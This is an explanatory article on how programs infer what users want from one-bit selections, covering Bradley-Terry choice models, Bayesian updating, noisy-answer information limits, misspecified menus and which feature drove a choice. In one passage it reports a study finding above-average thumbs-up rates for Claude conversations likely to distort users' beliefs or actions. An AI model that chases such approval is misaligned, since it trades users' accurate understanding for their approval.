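# Inferring what a user wants from binary choices between generated outputs

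## From a selection to an estimate of intent

Programs that generate text, images or interfaces usually start from a short request that leaves most of the result open. Many narrow it down using the user's reactions to earlier output. These reactions are often a single bit each, like picking one of two drafts, keeping or discarding an image, or pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Here, a *selection* is any such one-bit reaction, and *intent* is what the user wants the output to be or do in the present task, whether or not they have said it. The problem of inferring intent from selections predates these programs. Statisticians have modelled paired comparisons since the 1950s, and economists have argued since at least Paul Samuelson's work in 1938 about how far people's choices show what they want.

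Suppose a user asks for a lighthouse poster and gets two. Poster A has warm colours and no people, and looks hand-drawn. Poster B has cool colours and people in it, and looks like a photograph. The user picks A.

That click is a selection, the event of this user taking A over B today from this pair. It is easily confused with the user's preference, intent or longer-term interest. A *preference* ranks some outputs above others, and it may outlast the task; perhaps the user likes drawings better than photographs in general. Intent is what the user wants for this task. Someone who mostly prefers photographs can still want a drawing for a child's bedroom, so a program that relied on a correct estimate of their preference would make the wrong poster. The user's longer-term interest is what would serve them over months or years. If they are trying to learn illustration, a half-finished sketch might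 do more for them than either poster.

Designers already make some of these distinctions. The product recommender in *From Understanding to Action* (2026) prompts a language model for the user's "current demand rather than a broad long-term profile". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their underlying goals, unspoken background standards and long-term wellbeing. In practice, a response can satisfy one of these without satisfying the others. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues found above-average thumbs-up rates for Claude conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

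### What the formats record

A choice between two outputs records only which one the user preferred. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's public comparison site, where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed language models side by side, and votes for one. The site had gathered more than 250,000 such votes by February 2026. Visitors can also react to individual messages, and the project treats these reactions separately from votes because a person can like one model's reply and still vote for the other model overall. A vote doesn't show how good either answer is. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives on screen, and that every answer in the comparison may be wrong.

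When users accept or reject, they judge one output at a time. Cursor, a code editor, suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or ignores it and carries on. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how these reactions train the model behind the suggestions. In their simplified scheme, an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion gives an average reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.25. A model that maximises this reward therefore shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least one in four. The real reward is more complicated, but the training had the intended effect. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.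 A rejection here means that the programmer chose something else over the suggestion, which could include typing the line by hand. The full set of options, stated and unstated, is the *menu*.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings look similar to choices between outputs, but users can ignore them and mostly do. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a nine-week study of a coding assistant at Google, 372 developers produced about 36,000 turns of conversation and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), in which Meta's engineers describe building social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, reports that users often skipped the thumb when the bot asked a clarifying question and pressed it once they had a concrete answer. A poster program might therefore get no rating for asking "should there be people in it?", even if that question was the most useful thing it did.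 Users also tended to press the thumb at the end of a conversation, when they were saying thank you or goodnight. The ratio of ups to downs differed a good deal between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation.

The meaning of a thumbs-up also depends on what the user is comparing the output with. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from some set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. It cites experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. On this reading, a thumbs-up for poster A means that the user thought A was better than the poster they expected. The program has no access to the expected poster, and a user with low expectations will approve of something mediocre.

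Image generators often show a grid of, say, four pictures and let the user enlarge one. In a remark reproduced by Willison (2023), the AI researcher Jim Fan guessed that the image service Midjourney was treating each enlargement as a preference for that picture over the others. On this interpretation, one click on a grid of four yields three comparisons, which rank the chosen picture above each of the others but don't rank the others among themselves. However, a user may enlarge a picture only to check a detail, such as the hands, so an enlargement doesn't always indicate a preference.

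### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn any of these records into an estimate, a program needs a *choice model*, a rule that gives the probability of each selection from a given menu, based on the utilities of the outputs. *Utility* is a number for how much the user values an output. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for personalising language models from past conversations, equates utility with the user's subjective satisfaction, which no algorithm can observe directly, though behaviour offers indirect evidence of it.

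For pairs, the standard choice model is the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With u(A) and u(B) for the two utilities, it reads:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The probability of picking A depends only on the gap between the two posters' utilities. If the user values them equally, it is 0.50. A gap of 1 in A's favour gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88, while a gap of 1 in B's favour gives 0.27. Adding ten to both utilities doesn't change these probabilities, so the model allows for a user who picks A but dislikes it. Under the model, a user who values A more by 1 still picks B about 27 times in 100. The part of a selection that the utilities don't explain, such as the effect of haste, mood or a slip of the thumb, is called *choice noise*.

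A utility gap of 1 is defined as the gap that produces a 73% pick rate. Jeon and colleagues write the model with an extra factor, β, that multiplies the utilities and represents how reliably the person follows them. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they almost always take the better option. The formula above sets β to 1. Because β multiplies the utilities, selections from pairs alone cannot distinguish a strong preference from reliable choosing.

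The same rule also covers the other formats. For a grid, the probability of picking one picture is exp(u) for that picture divided by the sum of exp(u) over all of them. If four pictures are equally good, each has a probability of 0.25. If one picture's u is higher by 1 than that of the other three, which are equal, its probability is about 0.48. For a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Jeon and colleagues use the two-option formula with the expected output in place of B. This is neat, but the difficulty is then that somebody has to guess the expected output.

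### Running the model backwards

The model so far predicts selections from utilities. The program must instead infer utilities from a selection, which it can do using Bayes' rule. For each hypothesis about the user, it multiplies the hypothesis's probability before the selection by the probability of the selection if the hypothesis were true. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

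The lighthouse example below uses invented numbers. Suppose there are three hypotheses about what the user wants: a storybook picture, a travel advert, or any lighthouse at all. The program initially treats the travel advert as most likely, based on the wording of the request. Each hypothesis implies a difference in utility between A and B, which determines the probability that the user picks A.

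| What the user wants | Probability before | u(A) − u(B) | Chance of picking A | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storybook picture | 0.30 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Travel advert | 0.50 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Any lighthouse | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

One selection has changed which hypothesis is most probable, but the travel advert still has a probability above one in four, because people who want a travel advert sometimes pick the drawing. The probability of "any lighthouse" has barely changed, because the chance of picking A under that hypothesis is close to the average across all three. If the user picked the storybook-like option from a second pair with the same utility gaps, the probability of the storybook hypothesis would rise to 0.73. This calculation multiplies the likelihoods of the two selections, which is valid only if the selections are independent given the utilities.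 That assumption fails if the user picks A again just to be consistent with the first choice.

A very high β would have given a much more extreme result. In the limit, the user never errs, so the click becomes a hard constraint that u(A) is at least u(B), and the probability of the travel advert drops to zero. The certainty of the conclusion therefore depends heavily on how reliable the designer assumes people to be. Apart from the user's one click, the designer supplied everything in the table: the hypotheses, the starting probabilities, the gaps and the choice model.

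### Predicting the next click, or reading the mind behind it

A program that estimates utilities this way will often predict later selections well, but Kleinberg et al. (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that it may still not have found out what the user wants. They give the example of an imaginary smart pantry that restocks based on what its owner eats. It reliably keeps milk in stock. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos and had been managing it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that Doritos get eaten, so it replaces the small bags with large ones and then stocks more of those. Its predictions are excellent, but the owner is eating far more Doritos than they want to.

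If the owner takes a large bag over a small one nine times in ten, the Bradley-Terry model fits a utility gap of about 2.2 in favour of the large bag. Ten thousand more observations would make that estimate more precise without changing it. The model allows for random noise in both directions, but lapses of self-control consistently favour the large bag, so the model counts them as part of that bag's utility. Kleinberg et al. call this an *inversion problem*, their term for any case where the goal involves a mental state that the behavioural data do not measure directly. They compare it to sonar, where converting an echo time into a distance requires a theory of how sound travels in water. Inferring a want from a click likewise requires a theory of how wants produce clicks, and Bradley-Terry is a very simple one.

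The right answer is less clear than the pantry example makes it look. By "preferences" Kleinberg et al. mean what people would choose if they deliberated more, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) similarly distinguishes the preferences a person's behaviour reveals from those the person would have if rational and informed, and says an agent could follow either. It calls satisfying revealed preferences at best "a very weak proxy" for happiness or autonomy. But Kleinberg et al. also note that automatic responses can beat deliberation in familiar settings, and choosing between two posters at a glance seems a plausible example.

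The pantry is fictional, but the paper also draws on an audit of Facebook. The algorithm that ranks posts gave lower positions to posts from friends of another race or religion, although users said in a survey that they valued these posts equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends, a choice people make more deliberately, showed no such pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. This is decent evidence that quick selections can reflect biases that the people making them would disown, though it comes from ranking other people's posts rather than generating new ones.

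Whether a designer faces an inversion problem depends on the goal. Cursor aims to make programmers more productive. Prediction would be enough if it only wanted a high acceptance rate, but in the simplified scheme a suggestion that the programmer accepts and deletes a minute later still receives a reward of 0.75. Even a partial correction can help in such cases. Kleinberg et al. use search engines as a precedent. Eye-tracking studies showed that people click higher results partly because they are higher, and engineers improved the rankings by correcting for this, without fully explaining what searchers had in mind. Designers can also ask a small sample of users what they wanted and use the answers to interpret everyone else's clicks.

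### Where selections sit among ways of conveying intent

Inversion assumes that the user's choice reflects an intent that can be recovered. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge when that assumption holds. It reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems for writing, coding, design and similar open-ended work, and classifies how each system handles intent along six dimensions, one of which is explicitness. Intent is explicit when the expression itself specifies what would satisfy the user, as a stated request or a slider setting does. It is implicit when the system has to infer substantial parts of it from an example, a rough sketch or, in the extreme case, behaviour that the user never addressed to the system. By that definition, the lighthouse request is explicit about the lighthouse, but the choice of A leaves the program to infer nearly everything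 that made A the better poster.

Another dimension in the review, called the gap, is why a detail is missing, and it matters more for the arithmetic above. The user may not care whether the poster has people in it. They may already want an empty shore but not have said so. Or they may have no view until they see people in front of the lighthouse and find that they mind. Bayes' rule fits the second case best, because the user's utilities existed before the click. One of the reviewed systems, VIVID, is built for that case. It generates four versions of a teaching dialogue, and the instructor picks the one closest to the lesson they already intended. It fails if none of the four is close, because picking doesn't let the instructor supply a fifth.

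The classification describes what designers assume about users, because Ram and colleagues coded how each system construes intent. Papers about the systems do not show what users were thinking. Still, they found that systems tend to generate something and ask for a reaction whatever the kind of gap, even when the user could simply have said what they wanted. Where the user had no settled view, the options help to form one. "A different candidate set would have produced a different intent," they write. For example, the same user might have ended up wanting a woodcut if the options had been a woodcut and a watercolour instead of A and B.

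## How much a single selection reveals

How much a selection reveals about what a user wants depends on the options shown, even when the user knows what they want before seeing any of them. A user who picks one poster from a page of twenty has passed up nineteen others, but picking the only poster on a page reveals almost nothing.

When people watch someone choose, they seem to allow for other features of the option that could explain the choice. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. But if it was also the only box with a cookie, she may just have wanted the cookie.

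### What people infer from a bag of candy

In the first of three experiments, Jern and colleagues gave 85 undergraduates a set of 47 cards, each showing one choice someone had made. For 43 of the students, the options were bags of candy, and the chosen bag always contained a piece of candy X. These students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. They knew nothing about how good any of the candies were. The other 42 students saw the same choices with electric shocks in place of candies, and judged how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X.

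To predict these orderings, the researchers added up the utilities of the candies in each bag, applied the exponential choice model, and used Bayes' rule to infer utilities from choices. As a simplified example, suppose every other candy has a utility of 1 and X is worth either 1 or 4. The last column below is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the choice multiplies the odds that X is worth 4.

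| Bag taken | Bags left behind | Chance if X is worth 1 | Chance if X is worth 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | One bag with A, B, C and D | 0.047 | 0.50 | 10.5 |
| X | Four bags with one candy each | 0.20 | 0.83 | 4.2 |
| X | One bag with A | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| X, A, B and C | One bag with D | 0.953 | 0.998 | 1.05 |
| X and A | One bag with X and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Taking X over a bag of four other candies raises the probability that X is worth 4 from 50% to 91%. Taking X and three others over a single candy raises it from 50% to only 51%, because nearly everyone takes four candies over one. The top two rows involve the same five candies and differ only in how they are packed. The same problem arises in a poster program if A is warmer in colour than B but also sharper and better composed. Most users would then pick A whatever they thought of warm colours, so even a careful,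 sincere selection would be poor evidence about colour.

The students' average order matched this kind of reasoning closely. Jern and colleagues ranked the cards by the expected utility of X after the choice, and also by the probability that X was the chooser's favourite. For candies, both rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' order, where 1 means identical orders. For shocks, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.93.

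Leaving out part of Bayes' rule made the predictions much worse. Ranking the cards by how probable the choice would be if X were the favourite gave correlations of −0.51 for candies and −0.28 for shocks. This ranking puts cards with only one bag at the top, because a person with one option is certain to take it. Ranking the cards by how improbable each choice was overall gave 0.74 and 0.59. This ranking fails when X is in every bag, because any particular pick from four bags is somewhat improbable but tells us nothing about X.

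An older idea in psychology is that people use rules of thumb, such as counting what the chooser passed up. Jern and colleagues listed ten such features and fitted weights to them. For candies, all ten together fit people's judgments less well than the Bayesian model, which had no fitted weights. For shocks, two features fit better than the model, and a single feature described 21 of 39 students better than the model did. So people may reason differently about choices between bad options, which is roughly the situation of a user choosing between two poor drafts.

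The second experiment included a case that the rules of thumb couldn't settle. One person takes a bag with only X over a bag with C or a bag with E. Another takes a bag with X and A over a bag with B and C or a bag with D and E. The second person passed up more candies, but also took something besides X. Participants thought the first choice was stronger evidence of liking X, as the model predicts. If every other candy is known to be worth 1, the two choices are equally strong evidence. The difference comes from not knowing what the other candies are worth, and bigger bags add more of that uncertainty.

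Jern and colleagues' third experiment tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. If a chooser always takes the option with the highest utility, seeing them take X over A a second time adds no evidence. Under the exponential model, a second identical choice would raise the ratio in the numbers above from 1.9 to 3.6. Thirty participants compared eight pairs of cases in which a perfect maximiser's choices would be equally informative. In all eight, they judged the case favoured by the exponential model to be stronger evidence, so they evidently allow for noise in people's choices. But because the choosers were hypothetical, the experiments show how observers interpret choices and can't show how often they are right.

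Language models appear to interpret selections in a similar way. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, reran the 47-choice task on several models of that year. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks. The models also predicted real people's choices between gambles. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with which gamble had the higher average payout, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. This suggests that a language model may take proper account of the options offered and still treat each click as more deliberate than it was. The evidence is indirect, because someone who turns down a risky gamble with a higher average payout may still be following their own preferences.

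### The most that one answer can carry

However the program chooses the menu, a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit of information on average. A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. An answer reaches this maximum only if yes and no were equally likely beforehand and the user never errs. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) gives the classic consequence that finding an unknown item takes, on average, at least as many yes-or-no questions as there are bits of uncertainty about it. For 20 equally likely targets, the uncertainty is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Four answers can distinguish at most 16 targets, so a program needs at least 5 answers to be sure of finding the right one.

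Errors make this much more expensive. If each answer is wrong with probability e, it carries at most 1 − H(e) bits, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

An answer that is right 80% of the time carries at most 1 − H(0.2) = 0.28 bits, where H is the binary entropy. Finding one of 20 equally likely possibilities takes 4.32 bits, so at that rate it takes about 16 answers, compared with 5 if every answer were right. In the Bradley-Terry model, 80% reliability corresponds to a utility gap of about 1.4 between the two outputs. With a gap of 1, reliability falls to 73%, each answer carries at most 0.16 bits, and the same search takes about 27 answers.

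The division comes from a result on noisy search. According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), about that many answers are both necessary and sufficient on average as the number of targets grows. For 20 targets, it is only a rough guide. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) gives a more detailed count, with an extra term that grows with the certainty required in the final answer.

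Real programs will usually do worse, because these figures assume ideal questions and independent errors. An ideal question splits the remaining possibilities in half, as "is it one of these ten?" does, and it is hard to ask such a question by showing someone two posters. The lighthouse example in the previous section started with about 1.49 bits of uncertainty over its three hypotheses, and the choice between A and B removes only 0.22 bit of that on average. If X is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4, the candy menu with a ratio of 10.5 yields 0.21 bit, and the one with a ratio of 1.05 yields 0.02 bit.

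One of the two choices on this menu multiplies the odds by 10.5, but the menu yields only 0.21 bit on average because that choice is the rarer one. The chooser takes the bag of four 73% of the time, and that choice multiplies the odds that X is worth 1 by only 1.9. Bigger menus can yield more, up to 2 bits for an error-free pick from a grid of four.

### Accepting and rejecting

A button for keeping or discarding a poster seems to ask about that poster alone. But the user has to do something if they discard it, and their answer depends on how good that alternative is. The choice model for accepting an output y is therefore

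P(accept y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(y) − c)))

where c is the utility of whatever the user would do otherwise. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with c in place of u(B), so c works as a threshold.

Suppose the program is unsure whether a user values a poster at 1 or at 3. The table uses invented values of c to show how the evidence from the user's choice depends on the alternative.

| What the user would do otherwise | c | Chance of accepting if u = 1 | Chance of accepting if u = 3 | Acceptance multiplies the odds of u = 3 by | Rejection multiplies the odds of u = 1 by |
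|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up on having a poster | 0 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| Press "try again" | 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Draw it themselves | 4 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 5.7 | 1.3 |

Somebody with no other way to get a poster will accept almost anything, so an acceptance means little, but a rejection is strong evidence against the poster. A skilled illustrator, who can make their own, rejects most posters, including good ones, so their acceptance is more informative. If the program assumes that the illustrator would otherwise have gone without a poster, it will treat a rejection as evidence of strength 5.7 instead of the correct 1.3.

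The value of trying again also changes during a session, depending on how good the user expects the next picture to be and how much time or how many credits another attempt takes. Someone who rejects five posters and accepts the sixth may like it more than the others, or may have stopped expecting anything better. A user who gives up will often leave without pressing anything, and these missing reactions create a separate problem for a developer who trains on the rest.

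Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build the threshold into the training data for a reward model, which scores outputs by how much people should like them. Labellers see two answers and can pick either one or reject both (the *outside option*). The threshold varies with the request, since people tolerate small errors in a creative piece that they wouldn't tolerate in a factual answer. The reward model learns u(y) − c directly, so a score above zero means that an answer is good enough. Comparisons between two answers can't establish this on their own. The public dataset HelpSteer2-Preference already has a label for "Neither response is valid", but Rho and Lee note that its creators used the label only to filter those examples out.

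Rho and Lee tested the idea on a common method called best-of-N, in which a program generates N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. On 1,000 prompts, the number of unacceptable answers that the model passed as acceptable rose from 104 with one attempt to 210 with 32, even though average quality improved. More attempts give the model more chances to overrate a bad answer. When Rho and Lee generated the answers in two batches of 16 and raised the passing score to allow for the number of attempts, the count fell to 63, and average quality dropped only from 0.486 to 0.466. A sentiment classifier, rather than people, scored continuations of film reviews, and the researchers added exactly the kind of noise that the choice model assumes. The result is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show how real users' thresholds behave.

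Other systems fix the threshold. *PREFER* (2026) describes a program that summarises reviews and learns which aspects of a product each reader cares about. In one of its simulations, the feedback is a score between 0 and 1 that depends on how far a summary's utility exceeds 1/K, the constant utility of a baseline that treats all aspects alike. This is a reasonable way to test a learning algorithm, but real readers presumably compare a summary with reading the reviews themselves, which takes more effort when there are three hundred reviews than when there are three.

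Even with a correct threshold, a user may also reject an output because it was too much trouble to check. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) model a user who either accepts a proposed edit or keeps the current draft. The chance of acceptance rises with the improvement and falls with the distance between the edit and the draft, because big changes take more effort to evaluate. In their example, an edit at distance d improves the draft by d but takes 0.5d² of effort to evaluate. The user accepts an edit at distance 1 with probability 0.62, at distance 2 with probability 0.50, and at distance 3 with probability 0.18. The edit at distance 3 improves the draft the most but the user rejects it most often, so a program that treats every rejection as dislike would conclude that the user wanted the smallest change.

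Zhu and colleagues also show that the edits most informative about a user's evaluation costs are ones the user will probably reject. In the illustrative case, these edits lie at a distance of about 3. So a program that only proposes safe edits will have trouble learning whether its user is hard to please or just busy. This result is about their model, which they tested in simulations without human users.

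### Menus that nobody wrote down

Reward-rational choice, the framework of Jeon and colleagues, extends the same treatment to every kind of feedback. A designer has to specify the menu and a *grounding function*, a rule that maps each option to the outcome it represents. The grounding function is necessary because pressing a button has no utility in itself. The designer can then calculate the probability of a piece of feedback from the utilities of these outcomes, using the same formula as for a pick from a grid.

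A person who presses a robot's off switch chooses what the robot has done so far, followed by standing still, over letting it continue its plan. Pressing the switch is therefore evidence that the person values the rest of the plan less than stopping. The same reasoning applies to a user who halts an image while it is still forming.

Typed instructions work this way too. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. The instructions they didn't give are therefore evidence of what they meant. Similarly, if the user of the poster program types "no people", a blank sheet would satisfy the request literally, but a user who wanted a blank sheet would probably have asked for one.

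Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback is itself a choice. Switching a robot off instead of correcting it suggests that a correction wouldn't have been enough. By the same logic, a user who types a sentence when they could have clicked thumbs-down has probably noticed something specific.

The framework is flexible, but it depends on guesses about menus. When someone demonstrates a task, Jeon and colleagues take the menu to be everything the person could have demonstrated. If a user uploads a picture to show the style they want, the menu is every picture they could have uploaded, including millions they have never seen. Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer may get such an unobserved menu wrong and therefore infer the user's utilities less accurately.

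### When the program assumes the wrong menu

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examine what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet on the shelf with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy wrapping, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

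In bad cases, the program infers the opposite of the truth. Suppose a user dislikes people in posters, so that each person shown lowers a poster's utility by 0.5. The user chooses a poster showing five people over another program's poster showing eight. With the correct menu, this choice favours "dislikes people" over "likes people" (a gain of 0.5 per person) by 4.5 to 1. But the program has no record of the rival poster, and it wrongly counts two of its own pictures further down the page, one with no people and one with two, as options the user saw. On that menu, the user chose the most crowded picture, which favours "likes people" by 13.5 to 1.

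Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated people and robots in small grid worlds, where the robot had to learn how much the person minded lava and long routes. They sorted the errors into five classes, according to how the real and assumed menus overlapped and whether the best option was really available to the person. The median loss was zero in every class, since a wrong menu often didn't change what the robot did. But the average loss was 2.06 in the worst class, with one case reaching 24.7, and no more than 0.23 in any other. The worst class was the one in the poster example, where each menu contains something the other lacks and the best option is only on the assumed one.

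Errors about the menu can also make a program overconfident or underconfident. In the grid worlds, assuming too small a menu tended to cause overconfidence, and assuming too large a menu tended to cause underconfidence. This doesn't seem to be a general rule, because in the candy example, a program that included only one of the four single-candy bags in its menu would be underconfident, using a ratio of 1.9 instead of the correct 4.2.

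Freedman and colleagues also prove that menu errors sometimes do no harm on average. This happens when the person would pick the same thing from either menu and the program is as likely to mistake the first menu for the second as the reverse. Every harmful mistake is then offset by the opposite mistake, which helps by the same amount. Products probably don't meet the second condition, because their errors tend to go in one direction, for example when users see less of the page than the program assumes.

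They tentatively advise assuming a large menu, because this makes the worst class of error less likely. However, assuming too large a menu is what causes the peanut error. In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had also considered a safer route that didn't end there. That one extra option led to a poor estimate and a loss of 0.67.

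Collecting more selections doesn't solve the problem of not knowing which options a person really weighed. Economists call these options the person's *consideration set*. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) warns that wrong assumptions about this set can make estimates inconsistent, meaning they may settle on the wrong value even with unlimited data. Averaging over every possible set is sound in theory but impractical, since a page of 20 pictures has about a million subsets. The method in the paper's title instead uses people's past choices as a stand-in for the options they considered.

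A program can know exactly what the user looked at and still count the options wrongly. Jern and colleagues give the standard example of a commuter choosing between a car and a red bus. If the city adds an identical blue bus, the exponential model counts it as another alternative to the car, so a decision to drive becomes stronger evidence that the commuter likes cars. Image generators can easily cause the same problem by filling a grid with near-copies. If the user picks A from a grid with three versions of B, the model multiplies the odds that A is one unit better than B, rather than equally good, by 1.9. If the user saw the three versions as one option, the correct multiplier is about 1.5.

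Better record-keeping, such as logging which pictures were on screen, can recover some of the menu. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) notes that full tracking is difficult and that users also find things outside the system, and suggests adding a "no-choice" alternative to the model. In a poster program, this could be a button marked "none of these". The button would still combine users who want another attempt with users who are about to draw the poster themselves, and the two groups have different thresholds for accepting a picture. Separate buttons would help identify which alternative each user preferred to the pictures shown.

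## Which difference drove the selection

Even a complete record of which posters the user compared may not reveal why they picked one. Poster A has warm colours, no people and a hand-drawn look, and poster B differs in all three ways. The user could have chosen because of any of these differences, a mixture of them, or something nobody listed, such as the size of the lighthouse. *Attribution* means deciding which difference between the options led to the choice.

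Three hypotheses could explain the choice of A: the user cares only about warmth, only about the absence of people, or only about drawing style. Each starts with a probability of 1/3. Suppose that when the posters differ in the feature the user cares about, the user picks the one with that feature 90% of the time, and otherwise picks at random. All three hypotheses then give a 0.90 chance of picking A, so the choice of A leaves each at 1/3. A hundred more choices between posters like A and posters like B wouldn't change these probabilities either.

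The click is still strong evidence against the idea that the user only wants cool colours, because such a user would have picked A just 10% of the time. But it doesn't distinguish between three tastes that all favour A.

Now suppose the program shows two hand-drawn posters without people, one warm and one cool, and the user picks the warm one.

| What the user cares about | Probability after picking A | Chance of picking the warm poster | Probability after picking it |
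|---|---|---|---|
| Only warmth | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Only the absence of people | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Only drawing style | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

Warmth is now the leading hypothesis, but its probability is still below one half, because users who don't care about colour pick the warm poster half the time. Five such picks in a row would raise that probability to 0.90. Testing one difference at a time is slow when outputs differ in dozens of ways, so how quickly the program can infer what the user wants depends a good deal on which pair it shows next.

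### How a model shares out the credit

Most systems don't work with three tidy hypotheses. They represent each output as a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and treat its utility as a weighted sum of those numbers. The program then has to learn the weights. In the lighthouse case, give a poster 1 for each of the three features it has and 0 for each it lacks. The utility gap between A and B is then

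u(A) − u(B) = w(warm) + w(no people) + w(drawn)

If the weights add up to 2, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a 0.88 chance of being chosen. Weights of 2, 0 and 0, of 0, 0 and 2, or of 3, −2 and 1 would all give that same probability, so the choice between A and B can't distinguish them. Developers usually choose among them by adding a penalty for large weights, which favours an equal split of 0.67 each.

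An equal split can make bad predictions. Someone with a weight of 2 on drawing style and 0 on everything else would choose a cool drawing with people over a warm photograph without them 88% of the time, but the equal split predicts only 34%. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) lists *partial identification* among the tools for such cases. This method avoids the problem by reporting the whole range of answers consistent with the data, although that range is very wide after one click on A.

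More data helps only if the features sometimes occur separately. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat the pair shown to a person like a treatment in a medical trial, and the selection as its outcome. To learn what each feature does, they require, among other conditions, that every combination of features can occur. If warm posters are always drawings, nobody can tell from selections alone whether warmth or drawing had the effect.

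They also tested the more common case, where two features usually go together. They took answers already scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and computed selections from a utility that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and following instructions the rest. They then trained models on the text and the selections, without the scores. When the two scores were uncorrelated in training, the models correctly predicted 64.5% of selections in a test set where truthful answers tended to follow instructions badly. When the correlation in training was 0.9, accuracy on such a test set fell to 57.8%.

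On new pairs that resembled the training pairs, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. A developer who ran only that test would have little reason to suspect a problem. The correlation in the full dataset used for the experiment is 0.63, so the problem could plausibly arise in practice. Because the selections were computed, the experiment isolates the effect of correlated features and leaves out everything else that makes real people hard to predict.

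Real data can mislead in the same way. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict people's choices between chatbot answers. In one dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Dislike of environmentalism seems an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. The selections fit both "dislikes sustainability" and "dislikes digressions", and a model that learned the first would avoid the subject even when a user asked about it.

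### Borrowing reasons from a language model

People are much better than a weighted sum of embedding numbers at working out which difference drove a choice. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, we assume that they liked the small classes, not the university's place in the alphabet. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses this example to argue that a program needs some prior idea of which differences people care about. The standard model treats all differences as equally plausible causes. The paper's method gets its prior idea from a language model, which was trained on many explanations of why people choose things.

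For films, for example, the researchers sampled 100 pairs, some similar and some very different. For each pair, they asked a language model to imagine a large, diverse group of people choosing between the two films, and to list five reasons for choosing each one. They asked for short, general tastes that would also apply to other films, such as "Drawn to slow-building atmospheric tension". The model then merged the approximately 1,000 reasons into roughly 50 themes, and condensed these into ten named dimensions, including emotional depth, action intensity, humour intensity and suspense.

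To make predictions with the named dimensions, the researchers connected each one to the embeddings. For suspense, for example, the language model compared many pairs of films and judged which had more. A Bradley-Terry model turned these judgments into a suspense score for every film. The researchers then fitted a direction in the embedding space that predicts the scores. With ten such directions, the program can describe the difference between two films in ten numbers instead of the embedding's 4,096.

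The program learns a user's ten weights, θ, from their choices. It can also use the user's comments on its inferences, which yield a second set of weights, θ̄. The fitted θ is the one that minimises

−Σ log P(observed choice given θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term measures how badly θ explains the choices. The second discourages large weights. The third pulls θ towards what the user said, and μ sets how strongly. If μ is 0, the program ignores the comments.

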